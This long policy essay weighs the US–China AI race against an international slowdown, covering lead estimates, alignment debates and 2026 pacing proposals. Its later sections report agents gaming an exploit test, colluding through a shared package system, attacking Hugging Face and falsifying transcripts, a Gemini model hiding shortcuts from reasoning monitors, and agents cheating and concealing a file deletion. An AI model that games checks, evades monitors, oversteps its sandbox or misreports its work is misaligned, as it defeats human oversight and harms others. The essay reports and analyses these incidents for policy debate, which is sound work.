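In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that makes forecasts about AI, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that turns these comparisons into a set of plans. In the plan it recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which is close to the ten-year deal in the first table. Timewell, a Japanese website, lists four alternatives to this plan. The plans differ mainly in how much time they provide for alignment.

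| Plan | What happens | Time for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| A | America and China agree to a delay and check that both keep to it | About ten extra years |
| B | America sabotages China's AI development | A longer lead |
| C | The leader spends some of its lead on safety | Part of a lead of 1–12 months |
| D | The leader races at full speed | Very little |
| S | Development of superintelligence stops indefinitely | No fixed limit |

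Plan C is the closest to the surgical pause. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* explains how a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months should carry it out. The company continues development until the AI is capable enough, though not necessarily trustworthy enough, to take over AI research and safety research. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy. It has to save some of the lead so the AI can develop its successors carefully before competitors catch up.

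The roadmap calls for stopping this late because stronger AI can do more of the safety work. The plan carries some risk of losing control earlier, in exchange for more time at this stage. If China's progress came mostly from stolen American models, though, America would give up almost nothing by slowing down earlier, because China would slow down too. America could match the speed at which China would advance without the thefts.

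The people who wrote this plan say that a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome". If that means the plan is more likely to fail than succeed, the first model implies that a ten-year deal would be better if it had at least an even chance of holding. The deal would also need to leave America content with whoever finished first, which the AI Futures Project can't guarantee.

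One option in the roadmap is for the leading company to stop racing, let others overtake it, put all its resources into safety and give the results to whoever is about to win. Most chief executives would reject this. It would show governments that the company took the danger seriously, but the winner might ignore the company's safety methods.

A leader in Plan C can also try to move to a better plan. The roadmap recommends that companies use their AI to improve the technology for checking an agreement, and to demonstrate the risks to governments that are not yet willing to accept the downsides of a delay. Even if a lead of a few months is too short to solve alignment, it might be long enough to make Plan A possible.

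## How large the American lead over China is

Estimates of the American lead differ partly because people use "the lead" to mean four different things: the capability of released models, the capability of unreleased models, compute, and deployment across the economy.

### Released models

The gap is usually expressed as the number of months between a new Chinese model and the older American model it roughly equals. Epoch AI, a research group, compares models using an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. In data through December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months.

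The American government has its own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026 it tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) treated AI models like students sitting an exam, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated these ability scores from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, using a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. V4 was roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

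DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. Much of the difference from CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics benchmarks, but on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, and can choose which results to publish. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but its estimate deserves more weight because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and some of them were private.

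The gap seemed to shrink over the summer. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found about as capable as an American model from six months earlier. In cyberattacks it matched one from four months earlier. Both GLM-5.2 and V4 are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their weights. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. This measures China's position only indirectly, because it compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones.

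| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's own results | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 overall, CAISI | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 in cyberattacks, CAISI | June 2026 | About 4 months |

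On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an even stronger model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a cushion of six to 12 months might have collapsed. Kimi had ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

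A week after the announcement, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a less favorable evaluation, the first version of their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked Kimi to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest American models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The tests covered only cyberattacks, so Kimi may have been closer to the frontier in other work.

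Some headlines give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. These figures don't form a series because they come from different tests. They also can't be converted into a lead in months, because two models that both score above 95% on an easy test will have a tiny percentage gap however far apart they are on hard problems.

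Estimates of the lead in months measure how long ago America had what China has now. China will need the same amount of time to reach America's present level only if it advances as fast as America did. America took about eight months to get from V4's level to the frontier of April 2026. If China moved two-thirds as fast, it would need a year.

### Compute

America's lead in chips is much larger. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, says that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures match those in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

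McGuire multiplied the number of chips Nvidia and Huawei would each make by the chips' processing performance, which he took from the companies' published plans. For 2026 he assumed 6.75 million Nvidia chips and two million Huawei chips, a deliberately generous figure that was double his central assumption for Huawei. Huawei would then make about 30% as many chips as Nvidia but supply only 4% as much computing power, because its chips would be much weaker. In his central case, Huawei supplies 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. Epoch AI separately estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

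These percentages don't measure China's share of the compute in use, because Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips and American developers also use chips designed by Google and Amazon. Anthropic cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. The gap between individual companies can be even larger. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

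A rough calculation converts such a ratio into a lead in months. McGuire says the compute used to train frontier models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a country with one-eleventh of the leader's compute would reach each level about 20 months later. If better methods also triple what developers get from the same compute each year, and both countries have those methods, the delay falls to about 11 months. CAISI's estimates of six to eight months are shorter than both, so Chinese developers must be getting more from their chips, using more chips than the ratio implies, or copying American work.

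### Deployment

China already installs more industrial robots than America and leads in AI patents and publications, according to Fortune's (2026) report on the Stanford index. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chips and accept being one or two years behind in models, while using its advantage in applications.

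Anthropic says a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead if it put them to work faster in its economy and security services. Lower prices may help China do that. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, and DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of the seven benchmarks for which CAISI compared costs. But Anthropic also says businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than the best closed ones. Deployment matters a great deal for trade and military power, but less for who could build superintelligence first.

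### Unreleased models

Comparisons of public models leave out models that companies haven't released publicly. In spring 2026, such comparisons would have underestimated the American lead because they excluded Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April. Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench when CAISI tested it, while GLM-5.2, released two months later, scored 42%.

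If American companies typically hold a new model back for three months while Chinese companies release theirs at once, the real American lead is three months longer than the lead measured by public releases. The two are the same if both countries' companies wait equally long. Anthropic says that Chinese developers also seem to be keeping more of their best models private, so the difference could be small. Unreleased models matter because companies can use them to develop the next ones.

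### How a lead leaks

One way to catch up is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of American outputs. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) thought this only partly explained China's progress.

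*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation, or training on answers from frontier models, gives a new model a good start in reasoning but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Evidence from November is mixed. Z.ai missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had made distillation harder, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. But that same month Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three to four times its size. The Business Times reported both in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

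Chinese developers also get American chips despite export controls. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Developers can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them, and Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asian datacentres. An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts such rentals. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times.

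Legal sales could matter more than either route. McGuire calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute in 2026 than it could otherwise produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

Research also spreads through papers, products and people who change jobs. Epoch AI lists copying frontier innovations as one way companies with little compute keep up. The exchange goes in both directions, since American developers have adopted techniques that Chinese developers pioneered.

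China could erase the lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, but it would still need compute to run the model and train its successor. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China steals both weights and research secrets but remains three to six months behind through 2028 because it has too little compute.

### Forecasts about Mythos

In April 2026, gentic.news' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that Amodei expected China to match Mythos within 12 months. The article is AI-generated and reports the remark second-hand, so it is weak evidence of his exact view, and "within 12 months" gives only an upper limit on how long China would take. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Mythos a breakthrough but put the American lead at three to six months, as Curtis reported in *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*.

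In May, Anthropic estimated America's lead over China at several months or more. It thought America might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington stopped distillation and closed the gaps in its chip controls. The longer figure is what Anthropic hopes its preferred policies would achieve, so it doesn't contradict the shorter estimates of the current lead.

### Would an American slowdown slow China too?

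If Chinese developers depend on American models, America might be able to slow AI development in both countries by slowing its own. mtslive's *America First* makes this argument but calls it speculation, and asks for a measure of how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that people planning a slowdown should ask what the gap would become if America slowed. They separate China's own compute, talent and data from what it gets from America, including through distillation, chip smuggling, espionage and the use of American models in research.

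A simple model shows why the proportions matter. Suppose both countries normally advance at the same speed, and a share s of China's progress depends on America's. If America slows to a fraction r of its normal speed, China slows to 1 − s + sr. A lead of L months then lasts

L / ((1 − s)(1 − r)) months.

With America eight months ahead and moving at half speed, China would catch up in 16 months if none of its progress depended on America's, 32 months if half did, and 80 months if four-fifths did.

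The model is probably too favourable to a slowdown. China could still learn from models America had already released, so it might close much of the gap before the slowdown affected it. Smuggled and rented chips would also keep working. Nobody has measured s reliably. Z.ai's delay suggests s is above zero, and the techniques Chinese developers have invented suggest it is well below one.

American companies could also deny China new models to copy by delaying public releases while continuing their research. As mtslive points out, slower releases need not mean much slower progress inside the companies. Delaying releases could therefore preserve the lead, but it would not give researchers more time to work on alignment, because the companies would still be building increasingly dangerous systems at nearly the same speed.

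### A range in months

Measurements of released models support an American lead of roughly four to eight months in mid-2026, and six months is a reasonable single estimate. Claims that China has almost caught up depend heavily on user votes and on benchmarks that developers chose themselves. Claims that the lead is a year or more depend on forecasts, or on unreleased models that outsiders can't compare.

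The lead may have grown since the summer. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimated that the gap could be as large as nine months, as Chinese developers faced tighter limits on chips and distillation. Unreleased American models could add a few more months, but nobody has measured a lead of a full year, so it would be risky for a government to count on one.

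## How far each stance rests on solving alignment in time

If the choice between racing and coordinating depends on how long alignment takes, people who think alignment is tractable should be more willing to race, and people who think it is very hard should want a deal. The best-known figures in the dispute roughly fit this pattern, but many others don't.

### What the best-known figures believe

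Aschenbrenner calls himself a strong optimist about alignment, although he expects that the usual method, rewarding answers that people rate highly, will fail. *Situational Awareness* gives the example of a superhuman system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. People couldn't rate the code because they couldn't tell whether it contained a backdoor.

He lists several ways to fill the gap. AI models acting as critics could point human reviewers to suspicious lines. Researchers could build lie detectors from patterns inside the network, or read the reasoning that models write out before they answer. At OpenAI he helped test whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as people would have to supervise a superintelligence. The method closed part of the gap in ability between the two models.

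Aschenbrenner thinks such methods have a reasonable chance of aligning AI somewhat smarter than people, which would then help align its successors. But he admits in a footnote that muddling through is "in some sense a terrible plan", and he complained in 2024 that no company had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. The American lead in mid-2026 was about six months, half the minimum he thought reasonable for safety.

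Amodei's optimism is also conditional. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compares using them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and in September 2026 he wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In November he said he believed AI could be built safely and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

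That promise covers only Anthropic, and it would be hard to test, because a company that keeps finding and fixing problems can go on believing for a long time that safety is possible. In the same sentence, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. If Anthropic lost faith in alignment, the promise would require it to stop despite that fear.

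Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods will fail. Yudkowsky co-founded their institute, MIRI, in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it later helped to create the field of alignment. MIRI now says alignment is not on track to be solved before companies build such AI, and wants development to stop until it is solved. *The Problem*, a MIRI essay, calls extinction the default outcome unless governments intervene.

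MIRI and Aschenbrenner agree that current techniques won't control a superintelligence. They disagree about what researchers can achieve before one exists. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists this as one of three questions the book leaves open, along with how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on having AI systems that can be trusted to do alignment research before superintelligence arrives. If the first systems able to do this research are already deceptive, they could sabotage it.

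### Researchers who have become less worried

By early 2026 some researchers thought alignment was proving easier than they had feared. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

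One reason for this optimism is that models learn a lot about human values from the text they train on. Another is that progress has been gradual, so researchers can make mistakes with one model and correct them in the next. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objects that the field is still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, also expects many methods to fail once models are superhuman.

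Garriga-Alonso thinks researchers have room to make mistakes partly because no new model will suddenly give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. If so, it matters less who builds each model first, so his optimism supports racing less than it might seem to. As Katzke and Futerman argued, a sudden leap would make winning the race decisive, but it would also make AI hardest to control. Someone who wants to race therefore has to believe that AI will improve fast enough to overwhelm a rival but slowly enough for its builders to keep it under control.

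### Worried people who still want a lead

Someone can think the danger is high and still not favor a deal, because a deal helps only as much as it reduces the danger. Suppose one researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is 60% in a race and 55% after a ten-year delay, while another thinks it is 15% and 3%. The second researcher is much less pessimistic but expects the delay to reduce the risk by more than twice as many percentage points.

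Greenblatt thinks extra effort would help a lot. According to Transformer, he has written that political will for international coordination, together with large investments in safety, could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. But he also plans for a world without that political will. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by the time available for safety work, from ten years under strong international cooperation to a few months for a company using its own lead. *AI 2040* later sorted plans in a similar way. A researcher could think the ten-year plan is by far the safest and still work only on the company's plan, because no government seems ready to carry out a better one.

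Aschenbrenner gives a reason to expect that governments will never be ready for a safety treaty. A government that understands AI well enough to fear losing control of it will also understand its military value, so it will have reason both to want a treaty and to cheat on it. *Situational Awareness* calls hopes for such a treaty "fanciful" and points out that countries have struggled even with climate agreements, which ought to be easier. Someone much more pessimistic than Aschenbrenner could accept this argument. If no deal will hold, extra time can come only from a lead, however inadequate that lead is.

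Harris and Harris come close to this position. They wanted the lead, but their national project left open the choice never to build superintelligence.

Colleagues who share the same fear can also respond to it in opposite ways. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing the frontier companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade but stayed at the company. He evidently thinks working inside a leading company is a reasonable response to a danger of that size, though his job there doesn't prove he wants to race.

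### Optimists with reasons to want a deal

The fear of war gives people a reason to want a deal even if they think alignment will succeed. *Please don't win the AI race* imagines a country going to war rather than be ruled by a totalitarian AI, and argues that America's pursuit of a lead has put the real world on the same path. China would have more reason to attack if it expected America to keep control of its superintelligence, because America could then use it against China.

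Concentrated power is a similar worry, because a dictator could use AI to rule only if it obeyed. People with this worry could support either stance, depending on how much they trust the likely winner of a race. Someone who thinks any government would abuse such a system might want an international agreement that keeps it out of everyone's hands, while someone who thinks only authoritarian governments would abuse it might want democracies to lead.

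Other people think alignment is possible but don't trust companies to achieve it while racing. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, told an interviewer in December 2025 that safe AI could be built but that companies wouldn't build it without regulation. He thought their systems would have to be millions of times safer to match the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

### What surveys can and can't show

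*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the most relevant survey, covers 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the study of extinction risks. In February they estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine were 70% or higher.

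The survey had no direct question about support for a pause, so its results can't show whether the most pessimistic respondents were the keenest on one. One respondent suggested adding a slowdown, pause or moratorium to the list of areas that might need more resources, and would have given it "much more". When respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, the most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research. Respondents may have thought politics was the harder problem, or that technical work already had more money.

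Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Opinion leaned slightly against more resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI, though respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned in favor.

The sample isn't representative. One critic estimated that the people invited accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety, and complained that the organisers had given them influential memos to read. Another listed groups with distinct views, including MIRI, supporters of a pause, academic machine-learning researchers and people around Anthropic, who the critic thought were more favourable to racing. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented.

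Surveys of other groups give much lower figures. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The project's *FAQ* puts their median estimate for an outcome like human extinction at 5%, or 10% in one version of the question. Who took part probably explains much of the gap between 5% and 25%, since people who think AI is harmless seldom work on preventing extinction.

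A single estimate of the danger leaves out most of what people need to choose between racing for a lead and agreeing to a delay. A better survey would ask each person to estimate the danger under a race with a six-month lead and under a verified ten-year delay, and then ask which policy they supported. It should also ask how likely the delay was to hold.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

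The most striking evidence of 2026 came from an accident at OpenAI. In July the company ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks began to look for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the agents found that they could leave messages through a system they shared for installing software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

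Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they wrongly assumed that an automated grader would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. One agent coordinated hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to help the group. Others looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked contained false entries, all on a small scale.

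The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI also limited which dates they could investigate. Their account of the cooperation and the attack is based on a large record, but they may have missed some of the activity.

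Amodei sees the incident as a reason to slow down. The damage was small, but he thinks a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

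People who think alignment is tractable can point out that the agents were trying to pass a test, not take over the world, and that investigators could reconstruct what they had done from their written reasoning. People who want a halt can point out that the agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and carried it out anyway. The second group has the stronger argument for systems trained as these were, because ordinary training failed to stop hundreds of agents from cooperating in an attack, though nobody has shown that another two years of work couldn't prevent it.

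The incident also weakens the assumption that an American winner would be careful, since OpenAI is one of the companies that would have to use America's lead for safety. Other companies had similar problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already recorded 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents.

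### Hidden shortcuts and cheating rates

Investigators could follow the July attack because the agents wrote out much of their reasoning. An accident at Google shows how developers could lose that advantage. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have greatly overestimated its improvement.

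Aschenbrenner had warned against this in 2024, saying companies should avoid training models against their own monitoring systems because the models might learn to get around them. It is encouraging that Google detected the mistake, measured the effect and published it. But Google made the mistake despite its policy against penalising what models write in their reasoning, and a company in a close race would have less time to notice such a mistake.

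Both sides can also cite tests of cheating. In July Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked. In December the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on more ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

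| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The wide range of results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* supports Amodei's claim that the danger depends on how developers train their models. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, which people who favour an American lead can cite as a reason to keep it. Open-weight models from the American company Nvidia were also among the worst, and the two worst results came from American companies. The results for Google's two models differ almost eightfold, so a model's developer, like its country of origin, is a poor guide to how well it will behave.

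A low rate is also less reassuring when companies run huge numbers of agents. At 0.8%, a million runs would produce 8,000 cases of cheating. OpenAI had the best score less than five months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company may have improved its training quickly, or Gray Swan's 25 scenarios may not test for the kind of cooperation that appeared in July.

Cheating on small tasks matters partly because it may spread to other behavior. In August Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. The low scores are therefore good news about present systems, but they can't show whether alignment will work on a superintelligence. Gray Swan's researchers can still check whether an agent cheated, which may not be possible with a superintelligence.

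### The premise each stance needs

People who want a lead for the sake of safety must assume that alignment can be solved in the time the lead provides, and that the leader will use that time. The evidence from 2026 is fairly encouraging about reducing visible bad behaviour, but discouraging about how carefully companies work under pressure. Amodei's pacing plan tries to provide more time, so it can work with a somewhat harder alignment problem than a plain race could. Aschenbrenner's national project depends even more heavily on alignment, because it would need a trustworthy superintelligence to enforce its ban on others.

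Tegmark's claim that every side loses the race depends on nobody solving alignment in time. If a developer found a method that demonstrably worked on superintelligence, the suicide race would become an ordinary arms race. MIRI's case for a halt depends on the same premise, but not on a halt being likely to succeed. If racing means almost certain extinction, even a poor chance of an agreement is worth pursuing.

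People who want a deal because they fear war or tyranny could keep their position even if alignment were solved. They need to believe that superintelligence would give its owner enormous power, since otherwise there would be little to fight over, and that an agreement would restrain that power better than the winner of a race would restrain itself. Pessimists about alignment who still want a lead must believe that no agreement with China will hold. Good evidence that one would hold could change their minds even if their view of alignment stayed the same.

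## Slowing down while staying ahead

During 2026, several AI companies and many of their employees came to favor slowing AI development without giving the lead to China or a careless competitor.

### A pause with conditions attached

The Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, took the first step in June when it offered, in *When AI builds itself*, to slow down or pause if rival developers verifiably did the same.

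That condition is hard to meet. In a passage that the Council on Foreign Relations quotes, Anthropic says several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. In practice, one of those countries would have to be China. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic didn't offer to stop alone, because it thought a pause by one company would only change who was ahead.

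A writer in Lawfare noted that Anthropic, a market leader, was publicly offering to halt its most lucrative work, and asked whether competitors could legally agree to do this. Anthropic did not have to give anything up until others accepted the offer. But the offer showed that companies still lacked a way to verify a slowdown and a legal way to agree on one.

In July, employees of the frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,386 of them eventually signed, warns that AI capabilities might soon outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Some company leaders signed too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

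The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorses the request and describes it as preparation for later coordination. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of that summer's regulatory climate. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Because the wording was vague, people could also sign whether they wanted a halt soon or only the option to slow down later.

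Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. If the signatories meant what they wrote, the problem is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each company mainly needs reassurance that the others will slow down too.

### Amodei's three steps

By September, some company leaders were saying that slowing down was becoming urgent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported his statement on 9 September, along with OpenAI's decision to pause parts of its frontier work after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

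Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days later. That attack was one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Under his plan, outsiders would confirm that companies took enough time to align and safeguard their models. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

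1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some useful agreements between competitors could break the law.
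3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei calls the first step the key to verifying any commitment to pacing. Without evaluators inside each company, the second step would require competitors to take one another's word. The third step is even harder, because China would have to let outsiders check its developers.

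The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him on the day the essay appeared, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had publicly opposed slowing down. Trump was not interested, and Beijing dismissed the idea as fearmongering.

Those who agreed with the essay still had to work out what to do. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that the companies had no shared definition of paced research. They could define it by what models can do, by how much compute goes into research, or by how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. The government would then have to write the agreement into law. Leicht thinks the risk would be almost as high as before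 if even one major developer refused to take part.

### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei thinks a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks coordinated pacing could provide the extra year or two he wants for alignment work without companies losing their commercial advantage or America losing its lead.

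Whether it could depends on how much China would slow down too. Suppose, as in the earlier model of an American slowdown, that a share s of China's progress depends on America's. If America starts with a lead of L months, the most extra time it can gain before China catches up is

L / (1 − s) months.

This limit is the same whether America slows a little for a long time or a lot for a short time. With a six-month lead, America could gain six months if China's progress were independent, 12 if half of it depended on America's, and 24 if three-quarters did. In each case, America would end with no lead. So to gain a year or two and stay ahead, America would need heavy Chinese dependence on its work, a longer lead, or China's agreement. Amodei pursues the last two through export controls and talks.

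### The White House accord

The first government support was much weaker. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies at the meeting were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

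Amodei welcomed the accord because it advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. But these commitments cover how companies supervise their work, and a company could keep all of them while developing AI as fast as it liked. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### The speed limit

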